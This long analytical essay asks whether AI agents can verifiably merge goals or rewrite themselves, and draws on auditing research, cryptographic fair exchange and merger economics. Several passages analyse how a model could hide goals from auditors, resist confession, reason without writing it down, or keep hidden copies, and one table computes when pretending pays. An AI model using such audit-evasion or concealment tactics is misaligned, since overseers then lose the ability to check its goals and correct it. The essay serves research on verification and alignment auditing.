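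Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to the text of a program, which A can compare with the agreed text character by character, or to what a program does in its first million steps, which A can find out by running it. Strictly speaking, it doesn't apply to any real machine, because a machine with limited memory has a limited number of possible states. This is little help to A, because even a 300-bit memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

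B can make A's work easier by supplying a proof along with the program. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, an essay on how AI agents might safely exchange software, argues that the author of a program should do the hard work of finding a proof that it behaves as required, because the author understands the program better than the recipient does. The recipient then runs a simple checker to confirm that each step of the proof follows the rules, and doesn't have to trust the author. A digital signature, by contrast, shows only who sent the program.

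Programmers already use proofs of this kind to show that one part of a program can't access memory belonging to another. A could ask for a proof that nothing in B's program can overwrite the part that stores B's goals, which would rule out the timer. The proof also has to cover the instructions that the machine executes, because a fault in the compiler, which produces those instructions from the code programmers read, could break a guarantee proved only for that code. Some compilers come with a proof that they translate correctly, and others translate the proof along with the program.

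The essay also warns that a proof guarantees only the property it establishes. Suppose B proves to A that its program always chooses the action with the highest expected value by the combined function, which values trees. If the program's model of the world classifies statues of trees as trees, the program will carve statues and the proof will still hold.

Some participants in the forum discussion doubted that two minds of similar ability could inspect each other. One argued that the only way to be sure of another mind's motives may be to simulate it completely, which takes more computing power than the other mind has, so two equals couldn't both do it. Another replied with the example of airport security. A checkpoint only has to make smuggling hard enough that most travellers prefer to leave the contraband at home, so its designers don't have to be cleverer than every smuggler. This reply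 works if B designs itself to be easy to inspect, but it is much weaker if B is already a tangle that nobody designed.

### Minds with no utility function to read

Today's AI systems are tangles of this sort. They are neural networks, trained by adjusting billions of numbers, and nobody writes a utility function into them. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* distinguishes the claim that the first human-level AI will behave as if it maximised a utility function from the claim that AIs will increasingly do so as they move beyond human ability. Both claims are about behaviour. If an agent only behaves as if it had a utility function, the function summarises its behaviour, and there may be no line of code for A to read or B to replace.

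Dai also suggested that AIs would not need to write their values down as a formula. Each of two AIs could isolate the part of its network that encodes its values, and they could then optimise for a weighted average of the two outputs. If one network scores a plan at 0.8 and the other at 0.3, equal weights give it 0.55. To agree on the weights, though, they would probably have to look inside the networks, since either AI could have stretched the scale of its outputs beforehand.

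Dai expected that an AI whose values are too entangled to isolate would lose out to AIs that are nearly as intelligent but have separable values, because AIs with separable values can merge and so coordinate better. This assumes that separable designs can be nearly as capable, which nobody has shown. Dai also thought that AIs with simple values, such as paperclip maximisers, would have an advantage in making their values explicit and negotiating a compromise, and called this bad news for AI risk.

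If the parties build a successor, they don't need to find the old values, but they still have to learn what the new ones are. A and B can train a neural network together, watch every step and know every number in the result, and still be unable to say what it is trying to achieve. Dai's view that construction makes checking easier is convincing for a hand-written program, but watching a network being trained establishes only which program is running, not its goals. Watching does at least let each party stop the other from slipping in training data designed to favour its own side.

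### Proving what a machine ran

Remote attestation is one of two main ways to show which program a machine is running without rebuilding it. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into a chip in B's machine. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the software the machine loads, then signs the fingerprint with the key. A compares this fingerprint with that of the agreed program, and even a one-character change in the software would show up. But A has to trust the manufacturer and believe that B hasn't extracted the key. The manufacturer is therefore a trusted third party, even if it doesn't know about the agreement.

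The other way is a cryptographic proof of computation, which shows that a particular program, given a particular input, produced a particular output. A can check the proof with much less work than repeating the computation, and some kinds of proof let B keep the program or the input secret. Producing the proof takes B much more work than running the program. B could also run the agreed program, prove its output, and then act differently.

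In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues consider how states that distrust each other could check compliance with agreements on AI. They conclude that states can't yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one scheme, states would install special-purpose checking hardware in data centres and build another data centre that all sides had verified. This second data centre would run the checks that involve secret material and reveal only the results. The conclusion doesn't depend on goodwill, because the researchers assume that states will use AI for sensitive military and intelligence work and will want to keep that work secret.

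Such a system could enforce a limit on the computing power used to train a model and confirm that B is running the network it agreed to run. But a network that is waiting for a chance to exploit A would pass attestation just as well as one that pursues the combined function.

### Auditing for hidden goals

To learn a network's goals, researchers mostly question it, test it and look for patterns in its internal activity. They measure how well these methods work by running auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a secret goal and another tries to discover it. In an early game, three of four human teams found the goal. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes giving the same task to an AI investigator with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and reading its internals. The investigator succeeded in 13% of runs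 and tended to fix on its first idea. The success rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings. They had also used this game while developing the investigator, which may have inflated the results.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They instilled each behaviour with either examples of it or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any of them was right.

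In the earlier inspection example, B expected 5 − 4*p* if it pretended to adopt the sum, where *p* is its chance of being caught, and got 3 if it was honest. The table uses the success rates from *AuditBench* as values of *p*.

| Models and tools | Success rate | What a pretender would expect |
|---|---|---|
| All models, chat only | 35.5% | 3.58 |
| All models, best tool | 58.0% | 2.68 |
| Easiest group of models, average over tools | 51.3% | 2.95 |
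| Hardest group of models, average over tools | 22.2% | 4.11 |

With the best tool, pretending would be slightly worse for B than honesty on average. With the models that were hardest to audit, it would be much better than honesty, and a B that meant to cheat would make itself as hard to audit as it could. These models had learned their behaviour from examples and had gone through the stronger training against confession. No tool raised the success rate on them by more than about two percentage points.

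The test also didn't measure how often the investigator would accuse an innocent model, because all 56 models had something to hide. If an inspection wrongly fails an honest B one time in five, and the deal then collapses, honesty is worth only 2.6 to B. A would then have to catch pretenders more than 60% of the time to make honesty the better choice for B.

The audit procedure can also affect the result. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, had AI auditors test models for cheating on impossible coding tasks, scored from 1 to 10. In one pairing of auditor and model, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read records of the model's earlier tests. In another, it fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when the auditor was given a sample of real software. A and B would have to specify the procedure in the treaty, or each would argue for the version that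 made it look better.

A has one advantage over these investigators because it knows what B used to want. Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigators often had evidence pointing to the hidden behaviour but failed to think of the right explanation, and that testing an explanation is easier than coming up with one. A can test directly whether B has secretly kept its old goal, but it would have to guess at the goal if B had adopted a third one, perhaps as part of a deal with an outsider.

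### Reading the network's internals

In principle, A could ignore what B says and examine B's network directly. Some experiments of this kind have succeeded. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes planting odd objectives in two models, such as promoting a fictional brand of mousse and defending Ptolemy's astronomy. The researchers compared each model's internal activity with that of a panel of ordinary models, and looked for patterns that were stronger on texts showing the objective than on harmless ones. The pattern matching the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. But the researchers knew which texts to compare, and the ordinary models gave them a baseline. A might not have such a baseline for a mind unlike any other.

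In *AuditBench*, tools that read or altered the models' internals did less well than the best ways of prompting them. On the easiest models, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained harder not to confess, they lowered it by almost four points, partly because some results misled the investigator. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of these tools helped to expose it, but making the model write the user's side of the conversation did, because it kept inventing users from Anthropic.

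These methods can also find patterns that mean nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare the problem to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and appeared to find brain activity that tracked the people's emotions. Several popular methods for interpreting neural networks likewise give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Planted goals may also be unusually easy to find, because brief extra training leaves recognisable traces. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether tools that help in auditing games also help with behaviour that arises naturally.

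Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that Anthropic's team had found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms and now concentrates on work that can improve safety within 18 months. The team has had more success translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on this method, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

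Lindsey also explained why such tools are becoming more necessary. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of trouble, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. If the trend continues, A will learn less from what B writes.

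Other researchers are more hopeful. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated in 2026 that about 90% of the neuron responses examined in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main role, which would make networks much more orderly than most people had thought. The blogger Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, welcomed the result but didn't think it meant interpretability would soon be solved. A would need more than a list of these roles in any case, because A could know what every neuron in another agent does and still not know what that agent plans to do.

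### Copies and assets kept back

Even if A perfectly understood the program it was examining, it would not know whether a copy of B's old program was running elsewhere, because a program can copy itself to any computer that will run it. A can confirm that one machine runs the agreed program by examining that machine, but to confirm that no machine runs B's old program, it has to rule out all the others. People are easier to hold to agreements in this respect, as a reader of Dai's 2019 post observed, because they have bodies and find it hard to hide from the government.

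One forum suggestion was to keep B's machines too busy to run anything else. Suppose B's hardware can do 100 units of work a second and the agreed program needs 70. A sends B a stream of puzzles that take the other 30, such as finding a number whose cryptographic fingerprint begins with 40 binary zeros. Finding one takes about a trillion attempts on average, but A can check the answer by computing a single fingerprint. If B falls behind, it may be using its hardware for something else.

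The trick works only if A knows how much hardware B has and how efficiently B can use it. If B has secretly learned to run the agreed program with 60 units, it has 10 left for its old self. The trick also leaves an honest B with no spare capacity in an emergency. The participant who suggested it thought it might suit a short negotiation, or a strong party supervising a weak one, better than a permanent agreement between equals.

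Looking for hardware is more promising than looking for copies. Harack and colleagues argue that computing hardware is easier to control than data or algorithms because it is physical. They also argue that states can learn something about each other's computing and power infrastructure without anyone's cooperation, for instance from satellite images. They assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres, so inspectors can't check only the big ones.

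A stored copy of B uses no electricity and takes up little space, so A can probably never rule one out. But the copy can do nothing until it runs, and to do much harm it needs computers, money or allies. A hidden copy has almost nowhere to run if A and B together control nearly all the hardware and can account for it, but if outsiders own a large share, it can rent what it needs from them.

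## Why the process may stop at two groups

While many groups remain, any two that want to combine can ask a third to hold their assets or inspect them. If eight groups pair off, they become four and then two, with no minds left outside those two groups. Dai thought the process might stop there because it was unclear "who will act as the trusted third party" for the last pair.

Dai asked this only about minds that can rewrite themselves but cannot merge, and predicted in the same message that any society of AIs that can merge might become a singleton. Whether that difference is justified depends on what two parties can do without an outsider.

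### Many members, one interest

Suppose each of the last two groups has a million members. None of these two million minds can be trusted as a referee, because each group acts as a single party when it has a reason to cheat. Every member of A's group wants what the group wants, so it will vouch for A falsely whenever that increases the value of the group's combined utility function. The same goes for B's members.

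Cryptographers often assume an honest majority, meaning that more than half of the participants follow the protocol. This is reasonable if each participant decides separately whether to cheat, but minds that share a utility function will cheat together or not at all. If A's group has 70 members and B's has 30, the 70 can stop the 30 from cheating by outvoting them, but the 30 have no such protection from the 70. If the groups are the same size, neither can outvote the other.

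### Why somebody must go last

Computer scientists study a simpler version of the problem, called fair exchange. A and B each have a digital item that the other wants, such as a payment or a signed contract. In *Fair Exchange*, Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner require three things of a method for swapping them. If both parties are honest and want to go through with the swap, each gets the other's item. An honest party never has to wait forever. If somebody cheats, no honest party gains or loses anything valuable.

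Even and Yacobi proved in 1980 that two parties who distrust each other cannot exchange items fairly without a trusted third party. Suppose a fair method exists, and A first has enough of B's item to use it after round 10. B will send the message that completes it only if B already has A's item, say from round 9. But then B could have stopped after round 9 with both items, so the method was not fair.

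Slow messages add to the difficulty because A cannot tell whether B has stopped or is merely late. Chadha and colleagues relate the limit on two-party contract signing to the result that computers cannot be sure of reaching agreement if one of them may fail. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that even when messages are punctual and the parties' steps are synchronised, fair exchange is impossible without an identified process (a running program) that everyone can trust beforehand.

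The last two groups are in a similar position, since neither wants to change its goals before the other does. However, the 1980 proof concerns items that the receiver can use as soon as they arrive and that nobody can take back. A third party can sometimes repair a failed exchange by cancelling one item or producing a substitute for the other. Pagnia and colleagues therefore recommend that if the third party can cancel an item, its owner should send it first. In Dai's agreement, a third party with a copy of B's new program could easily run it. But A also needs the old B to be gone, and nobody can do that for B.

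According to Pagnia and colleagues, a third party is trustworthy only if the parties know what program it runs and it eventually responds to every request. Knowing the program takes detailed inspection of its code and secure hardware. A machine that A and B built together could qualify, because the third party does not need to be an independent mind with a history of its own.

### Tossing a coin without a referee

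The paperclip AI and the staple AI need to toss a coin before they combine. In the lottery that Kalai and colleagues describe, each names a number and the sum determines the outcome. This works only if neither sees the other's number before naming its own. Haitner and Tsfadia (2017) point out in *An Almost-Optimally Fair Three-Party Coin-Flipping Protocol* that a truly simultaneous channel would make the problem trivial.

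Encrypting the first choice helps only partly. Suppose the paperclip AI picks heads or tails and sends its choice encrypted. The staple AI replies with its own unencrypted choice, and the paperclip AI then reveals the key. The AIs make paperclips if the choices match and staples if they don't. But the paperclip AI knows who has won before it reveals the key, so it can withhold the key if it has lost. If the staple AI then tosses its own coin to get a result, paperclips win three quarters of the time.

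Cleve proved in 1986 that no protocol removes this advantage completely. In any two-party coin toss with *m* rounds of messages, one party can bias the result by an amount of order 1/*m*. The theorem assumes that the honest party must produce a result even if the other stops.

A simple defence is to toss many coins and go with the majority. A party that stops early can avoid only one unfavourable toss, and a single toss rarely decides the majority. With *m* rounds, the bias is of order 1/√*m*, or roughly 1% for 10,000 rounds. Moran, Naor and Segev reduced the bias to Cleve's limit, roughly 0.01% for 10,000 rounds, by hiding the real result in a randomly chosen round. Before that round the parties see coin tosses unrelated to the result, and afterwards the result is fixed, so a cheat gains only by stopping in the chosen round, which it has to guess.

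So Cleve's theorem is not much of an obstacle to two AIs that can exchange a million messages. Other joint calculations can also be nearly fair. *Secure Multiparty Computation with Partial Fairness* (Beimel, Omri and Orlov, 2010) compares each protocol with an ideal one, in which everyone gives their information to a trusted party and gets the result back. A protocol can match this ideal if a majority of the participants are honest. Even without that majority, some protocols can keep the difference below a chosen small fraction if there are few enough possible inputs or results.

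The bigger difficulty is that a fair result does not bind the loser, as in Dai's example of the ten-sided die. Haitner and Tsfadia mention protocols with almost no bias that let the honest party give up when the other cheats. These would not help here, because the loser wants the deal called off.

### Replacing a mediator with conversation

In game theory, a mediator takes private messages from the players and tells each what to do. For example, when two drivers reach a crossing, a mediator could toss a coin and tell one to go and the other to wait. Neither has a reason to disobey, because a driver told to wait would cause a crash by going.

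*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) examines when talking among themselves can give players the same result as using a mediator. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (Geffner and Halpern, 2023) extends the positive results to a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which no coalition believes it could gain by deviating, whatever has happened so far. In the table, *n* is the number of players and *k* is the size of the largest coalition that might cheat together.

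| Conditions | Players needed | If nobody colludes (*k* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Messages arrive on schedule | *n* > 3*k* | 4 |
| Messages may take arbitrarily long | *n* > 4*k* | 5 |
| Messages arrive on schedule, everyone knows the others' utilities, and the honest players can punish a cheat | *n* > 2*k* | 3 |
| The players use cryptography and a trusted directory of keys, and accept a small error | *n* > *k* | 2 |

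Two groups fail the first three tests however many members they have. If 100 minds form two groups of 50, then *k* is 50, and even the easiest of these tests requires more than 100 players. Two parties can pass the last test, but the result is only approximate, so one of them may still gain a little by deviating. They also need a directory that shows who owns each cryptographic key. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this moves the trust from the mediator to the directory.

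A mediator advises the players but does not force them to follow its advice, so these results are less relevant to Dai's question than they seem. If the mediator tells both players in the prisoner's dilemma to cooperate, each will still do better by defecting. The players at the crossing can talk to each other instead of using a mediator, but talking cannot make either of the last two groups rewrite itself.

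Cryptographic results can also make the groups' position look worse than it is, because cryptographers usually assume an adversary that will do anything to break the protocol, whereas A and B will cheat only if they expect to benefit. *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design* considers such incentives, including reputation, and finds that whether safe exchange is possible depends partly on how general the setting is.

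### Swapping secrets with nobody's help

*Two Party Fair Exchange* (2023) describes a way for two parties to swap secrets fairly without a third party. According to the paper, the proof that this is impossible applies only to perfectly secure methods that use no randomness. The new method uses randomness and codes that are slow, but not impossible, to break.

X and Y first exchange their secrets in a code that would take 1,000 years to break. Each then makes a list of 12,000 entries, only one of which is useful. Each takes one entry from the other's list, at the same position as the useful entry in its own. A technique called oblivious transfer prevents each from learning which entry the other took.

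If the useful entries are at the same position, Y gets the key to X's secret, and X gets the key to Y's secret encrypted with a weaker code that X could break in a month. Otherwise, both get useless data. Y tries its key to find out which has happened. If the key fails, Y shows it to X as proof and they start again with new keys. If it works, Y is supposed to send X the key to the weaker code.

If Y falls silent instead, X infers that the positions matched and spends a month breaking the weaker code. X cannot do this in every round, because 12,000 rounds would take 1,000 years.

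The method answers the impossibility proof, but only one attempt in 12,000 succeeds, and the paper concedes that it may never be practical. It also assumes that both parties know X's computing power to within a factor of ten, and that they cheat only by ceasing to send messages. Extra proofs could rule out other kinds of cheating. Even then, a dishonest Y gets X's secret a month before X gets Y's, which could be long enough to decide a war.

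The method doesn't help with changing goals or handing over factories. Y can send its secret in encrypted form beforehand, and X can recover it with enough computing. Y cannot send a change to its own goals this way, because X cannot make that change happen by computing.

### A successor that protects whoever goes first

In a merger, A and B build a joint successor and give it everything they own. If A transfers its assets first and the successor immediately serves both equally, B can keep its own assets and also benefit from half of A's.

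Dai suggested a remedy in the discussion of the 2009 post. The parties program the successor to act exactly as A would if B fails to hand over its resources, and exactly as B would if A fails to. It carries out the cooperative plan only if both hand over their resources. As with Dai's construction service, A risks nothing by going first, because if B keeps its assets, the successor uses A's assets as A would have.

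This design is consistent with the proof that somebody must go last. In that proof, B can use whatever A sends as soon as it arrives. Here, A's assets go to a machine that does nothing for B until B has transferred its own assets too. The machine acts as the third party, and A and B can trust it because they built it together.

A reader of the post doubted that two parties could transfer authority at the same instant, and compared it to two people agreeing to hang up the phone on the count of three. The design does not require simultaneous transfer, but it needs a deadline. Without one, B can wait to see how its own fortunes turn out.

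Suppose A and B have 100 units each, and B's holdings are about to rise to 150 or fall to 50 with equal probability. The successor gives each of them half of what it receives, and the merger is assumed to create no extra wealth. If both join now, each expects 100. B can instead wait, keep its 150 if its holdings rise, and join if they fall, in which case it gets 75, half of the combined 150. Under this plan, B expects 112.5 and A expects 87.5.

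Even with a deadline, B can hide some of its assets, as it could from the construction service. It could also attack while A is handing over its defences, before the successor is ready to use them. A successor able to act exactly as A would must contain A's program, so B may also learn A's secrets while they build it. A could instead ask for a clause that returns its assets, but it would then have to keep part of itself running to receive them.

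### Whether merging avoids the problem

Self-modifying agents can use a similar clause. Agent A changes first, and its new goal is to maximise the combined utility function if agent B has made the same change, and A's old function if B has not.

The wording matters because the clause switches between two utility functions. If the combined function is the average of the two players' payoffs, mutual cooperation scores 3, while defecting against a cooperator scores 5 by A's old function. The new A could therefore gain by sabotaging B's rewrite just enough for B to fail the condition but still cooperate. If the combined function is the sum, mutual cooperation scores 6, so A no longer gains from this sabotage. The sum and the average normally lead to the same choices, but not when the agent can influence which function applies. The parties could also decide permanently whether the condition is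 met, using a single inspection on an agreed date.

The clause in a merger depends on whether the successor has received B's assets, which it can check by counting factories and computers. In mutual modification, the clause depends on whether B's mind has changed, which is much harder to check. B could rebuild itself while A watches, as Freeman proposed, but its assets would remain in buildings and on hardware that B chose, and a hidden copy of the old B might know how to get into them. In a merger, a machine that both parties built takes control of the assets.

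Merging therefore removes most of the need to inspect existing minds, but it doesn't solve the problem of hidden assets. Dai had good reason to think merging could go further than mutual modification. The difference between the two is small if minds can rebuild themselves in front of each other, but large if they can only edit themselves in place, where nobody else can see the result.

### Paying in instalments

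Handing over assets gradually limits what A and B risk at each step, but with a fixed number of steps, one of them still has to go last. Suppose a unit of resources is worth 1 to its owner if they keep it, or 0.6 to each party if it goes into a joint project. If both start with 100 units and contribute everything, each ends up with 120.

If A and B take turns contributing one unit at a time, B will keep its last unit, because that saves it 0.4 and A has nothing left to withhold in return. A foresees this and keeps its own last unit too. B then has no reason to contribute its 99th unit, and the same reasoning applies back to the first, so two parties that reason this way will never start.

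They can avoid this by having no last step. Each round, each contributes a tenth of what it has left, as long as the other does too. Suppose both had *R* units at the start of a round and A has just contributed its tenth. If B stops now, it saves 0.4 × 0.1*R* = 0.04*R*, but A stops too. If B continues, both will eventually contribute their remaining 0.9*R*. B gains 0.2 from each pair of units, one from A and one from B, so continuing is worth 0.18*R*. This is more than B would save by stopping, so B contributes. After 44 rounds, less than 1% of the original assets have not been contributed.

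If the instalments were more than a third of the remainder, B would do better to stop. The calculation assumes that both parties are patient, that the assets are divisible, and that a small lead in resources does not let either party win a war. The instalments do not help to find assets that B never declared.

In the 2009 discussion, one participant objected that parties who could remove the risk from each instalment could also remove it from a single payment. But instalments only have to keep the risk smaller than what the cheater would lose by ending the arrangement.

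### Hostages

B could also reassure A by giving it a hostage, meaning something that B values and A can destroy. A hostage deters cheating as a bond does and must be worth as much to B, but it needs no third party to hold it.

Ideally, the hostage is worth nothing to A. A stock of staples would be a poor hostage for the paperclip AI to hold, because it could turn the staples into paperclips. Half of the code to B's vault would be better, since A cannot open the vault without the other half.

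A must also be willing to carry out the threat, but it may not be once it has adopted the sum of the parties' utilities. The parties may therefore need a device that destroys the hostage automatically, and they would have to agree on what evidence triggers it.

B may also have trouble getting its hostage back, because A can demand a ransom and B will pay anything up to the hostage's full value. If each holds a hostage, they have to swap them at the end, so again one of them must go first. If both have adopted the sum, they will want to release their hostages anyway. But if only A has adopted it, A will want to release B's hostage while B keeps A's.

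### A referee built before the last merger

The groups could build a referee while several of them remain. *Trustworthy Computing*, a forum essay from 2018, describes a society of AIs that monitor each other through jointly controlled programs, each of which examines one AI. Every member can read a program's code, and the program starts only after all members have signed their consent. It runs for a limited time before an updated version replaces it. If an AI breaks the rules, the members lend computing power to an enforcement program called the Sheriff.

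Suppose five groups build such a referee, and later mergers leave A and B with 45% of all resources each and the referee with 10%. The referee does not have to be stronger than either group, because if one cheats, the other and the referee together have 55%. This deters cheating only if the referee notices it in time and 55% is enough to defeat 45%. According to the essay, an AI might suddenly discover how to use its computers a thousand times more efficiently, in which case even 90% of everyone else's resources might not stop it.

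Building the referee early also lets more groups inspect it. With five groups, A might miss a flaw that B has planted, but three others also have a reason to expose it, whereas with only two groups A has to find every flaw itself.

But an old referee may not keep up with the minds it is supposed to restrain. Once only A and B are left, either can let the referee fall behind by refusing to approve an update. The five groups could authorise future updates in advance, but they would have to trust whoever writes those updates. If the referee improves itself, it may become too complicated for anybody to check.

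The essay argues that the hardest problem is creating a Sheriff that will shut down when its work is done, and that a short, well-defined task leaves less room for the Sheriff's values to drift than a permanent one. Supervising a merger is such a task because it ends when the successor has taken over. Supervising two minds that have rewritten themselves may last much longer, because each keeps its own assets and could still turn out to have cheated.

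### When three groups are left

With three groups left, A and B can ask C to be their referee, but C has a stake in the result. Suppose each group expects 100 units if all three stay separate. If A and B merge, they can bargain harder together, so C expects only 80. C can avoid losing 20 units by falsely reporting that B has cheated. It also has a longer-term reason to lie, because once A and B have merged, C will be one of the last two groups and will have nobody to referee its own deal.

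A and B could offer to pay C when the merger is complete. If they pay 30, C gains 10 from the merger, so it has a reason to overlook real cheating. If they pay exactly 20, C neither gains nor loses, but even a small bribe could sway it.

A and B may do better to pay C nothing and allow for its bias. C wants the merger to fail, so if it certifies that B is honest, A has good reason to believe it, unless B has paid C more than 20 to lie. An accusation from C is much less credible, and A should ask for evidence it can check itself. C can still block an honest merger if such evidence is unavailable.

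C could also try to replace one of the parties. Suppose any two groups could defeat the third and take all 300 units. If A and B plan to take 150 each, C can offer B 160 and keep 140. A can then offer C 150, which leaves B with nothing, and B can make a counter-offer. However the 300 units are divided, some pair of groups gets no more than 200 in total and could do better by excluding the third.

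All three groups could instead merge in one step. If only one of them cheats, the other two are an honest majority, so a coin toss can be completely fair. If the groups started with equal resources, the two honest groups also have twice the cheat's resources, so they can enforce the agreement as well as monitor it. The process could then go directly from three groups to one.

This works only if no two groups collude. Haitner and Tsfadia designed a three-party coin toss in which two colluding parties can bias the result only by an amount of order (log *m*)³/*m*, where *m* is the number of rounds. But this protects only the toss, and two groups that are strong enough can take the third group's resources. C's best protection may be that A and B would then have to complete their own merger without a referee.

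## Why some parties may prefer to stay outside

Even if enforcement is perfect, so that any group that agrees to combine can rely on all its members, some parties may refuse to join because they can be better off staying outside while the others combine. If everybody reasons this way, each waits for the others to combine.

### Three competing firms

Economists found this problem when they studied mergers. Suppose three identical firms sell the same product, and the price falls as their total output rises. Each firm chooses its output, taking the others' as given. In suitable units, a firm that produces *q* earns *q*(1 − *Q*), where *Q* is total output. With *n* firms, each produces 1/(*n* + 1) in equilibrium and earns 1/(*n* + 1)².

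| What the firms do | Each merged firm earns | Each separate firm earns |
|---|---|---|
| All three stay separate | – | 0.0625 |
| Two merge | 0.056 | 0.111 |
| All three merge | 0.083 | – |

The two merged firms earn 0.111 together, less than the 0.125 they earned before. If the outsider kept producing 1/4, the pair could cut its output from 1/2 to 3/8, push up the price and earn 0.141. But the outsider responds by raising its own output to 1/3. The pair's best output is then also 1/3, and the outsider earns as much as both of them together.

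Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983), in *Losses From Horizontal Merger*, pointed out this unexpected consequence of standard models of competition. An earlier version, *Losses from Merger* (1980), proves that in this example a merger of two firms always loses money if any other firm remains, and that a merger is never profitable if it includes fewer than 80% of the firms. A merger of all the firms is always profitable. Whenever a merger loses money, the outsiders gain more than the merging firms lose.

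When only two firms remain, they earn a combined 0.222 if they stay separate and 0.25 if they merge, so neither gains by staying out. In this example, the incentive to stay out exists only when there are three or more firms, whereas the lack of a third party is a problem only when two are left.

The order of joining matters too. Suppose two of the three firms merge first, and the merged firm then merges with the third, each side taking half the gain from the second merger. The first two firms end up with 0.0625 each, which is what they started with, and the third ends up with 0.125, so the whole gain from the two mergers goes to the firm that joined last.

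### Whether the others will go ahead

A firm gains by staying outside a merger only if the others merge anyway, and when there are three firms, the remaining two have no reason to. A firm that leaves a three-way merger should therefore expect the other two to separate, so it would earn 0.0625 instead of 0.083. Salant and colleagues suggest a model in which executives decide on mergers, knowing how the managers will compete afterwards. These executives would never agree to a merger that loses money for everyone in it.

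With six firms, one can gain by staying out of a merger. The other five earn 0.102 in total if they stay separate and 0.111 if they merge, so they merge. The outsider also earns 0.111, compared with 0.022 for each of the five and the 0.042 each firm would have earned if all six had merged. Only one firm can do this, because if two stayed out, the remaining four would lose by merging. The six may therefore compete to be the one that stays out.

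Debraj Ray and Rajiv Vohra developed a general theory of this kind of foresight in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements* (1997). In their model, the members of a coalition can bind themselves to any agreement, and anyone thinking of leaving predicts how the others will regroup. Ray and Vohra showed that the outcome may still be inefficient. Eric Maskin similarly concluded in a 2003 lecture, *Bargaining, Coalitions, and Externalities*, that when a coalition benefits outsiders, the coalition of everybody may not form, even if it would produce the most. In the three-firm example, if each firm insists on the 0.111 it could earn as the outsider, the firms need 0.333 in total, but merging would earn them only 0.25.

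*The Limits of Monopolization Through Acquisition* (Kamien and Zang, 1990) models firms that can buy each other and finds that they can monopolise an industry this way only if it has relatively few firms. If the same is true of minds, Dai's process might stall near the beginning, while there are still many groups.

### From firms to minds

Cartel members are tempted to produce more than their quotas. Minds that have adopted one utility function have no such temptation, but sharing it does not reduce what an outsider gains by staying out. The outsider still has its old goals and judges the offer to join by them.

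Self-modifying agents can also make commitments that the firms in the model cannot. The merged pair does badly because the outsider knows the pair will cut its output. If the pair binds itself to keep producing 1/2, the outsider does best to keep producing 1/4, and everyone earns what they did before the merger. Salant and colleagues note that a merged firm that can move first in this way never loses by merging. But the outsider could bind itself first to produce more, which would start another commitment race.

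The result also assumes that merging doesn't lower production costs, and small savings change it. Suppose a merger lowers the cost of each unit by some percentage of the gap between that cost and the highest price any buyer would pay. If the saving is more than about 3%, two of the three firms gain by merging. Above about 7%, the third firm would rather have an equal share of a three-way merger, with the same saving, than stay outside the pair. Above 25%, the pair can undercut the third firm so far that it earns less than before the merger.

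Outsiders can also benefit in ways that don't depend on prices. In the earlier joint project, a unit of resources was worth 1 to an owner who kept it, or 0.6 to each party if it went into the project. Suppose three AIs now have 100 units each, and the project is a defence against asteroids that protects all three whether or not they contribute. An AI that cares only about its own utility contributes nothing. Two that have adopted the sum of their utilities contribute everything, because each unit they contribute is worth 1.2 to them together.

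| Who has combined | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 100 |
| Two AIs | 120 | 220 |
| All three | 180 | – |

Here A and B gain by combining even without C, so C can expect them to do it. But each of the three would prefer to be the one who stays outside, and if all three wait for the others to combine, each gets only 100.

In this example the obstacle remains when only two groups are left. A and B would like C to contribute, but C loses 0.4 on every unit it puts in. A and B can compensate C only by taking units out of the project and giving them to C. Each unit moved this way gains C 0.4 and leaves A and B worse off by 0.6 each. Any division that gives C at least 220 leaves A and B with no more than the 240 they already have together. The process therefore stops at two groups even with perfect enforcement, unless A and B have something else that C wants.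 The first premise of Dai's argument, that optimising jointly is better for every party, is false for a party that already gets most of the benefit without contributing.

### "I join only if everyone joins"

A and B could announce that they will combine only if C does too. C would then choose between 180 inside the group and 100 with no group, so it would join. The same offer works for the three firms, since 0.083 inside the group is more than 0.0625 with no group.

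*Mergers for Monopoly* (Mackay, 1984) examines a promoter's offers to buy up a competitive industry. John McGee had argued in 1958 that, without legal restraints, anyone could do this by promising owners a share of the future monopoly profits. Mackay replied that well-informed owners will not sell for less than they could earn by staying independent and benefiting from the higher price after the merger. The merged firms have to hold back output to keep the price up, so each earns less than an independent firm, and the promoter can't afford to pay the owners that much.

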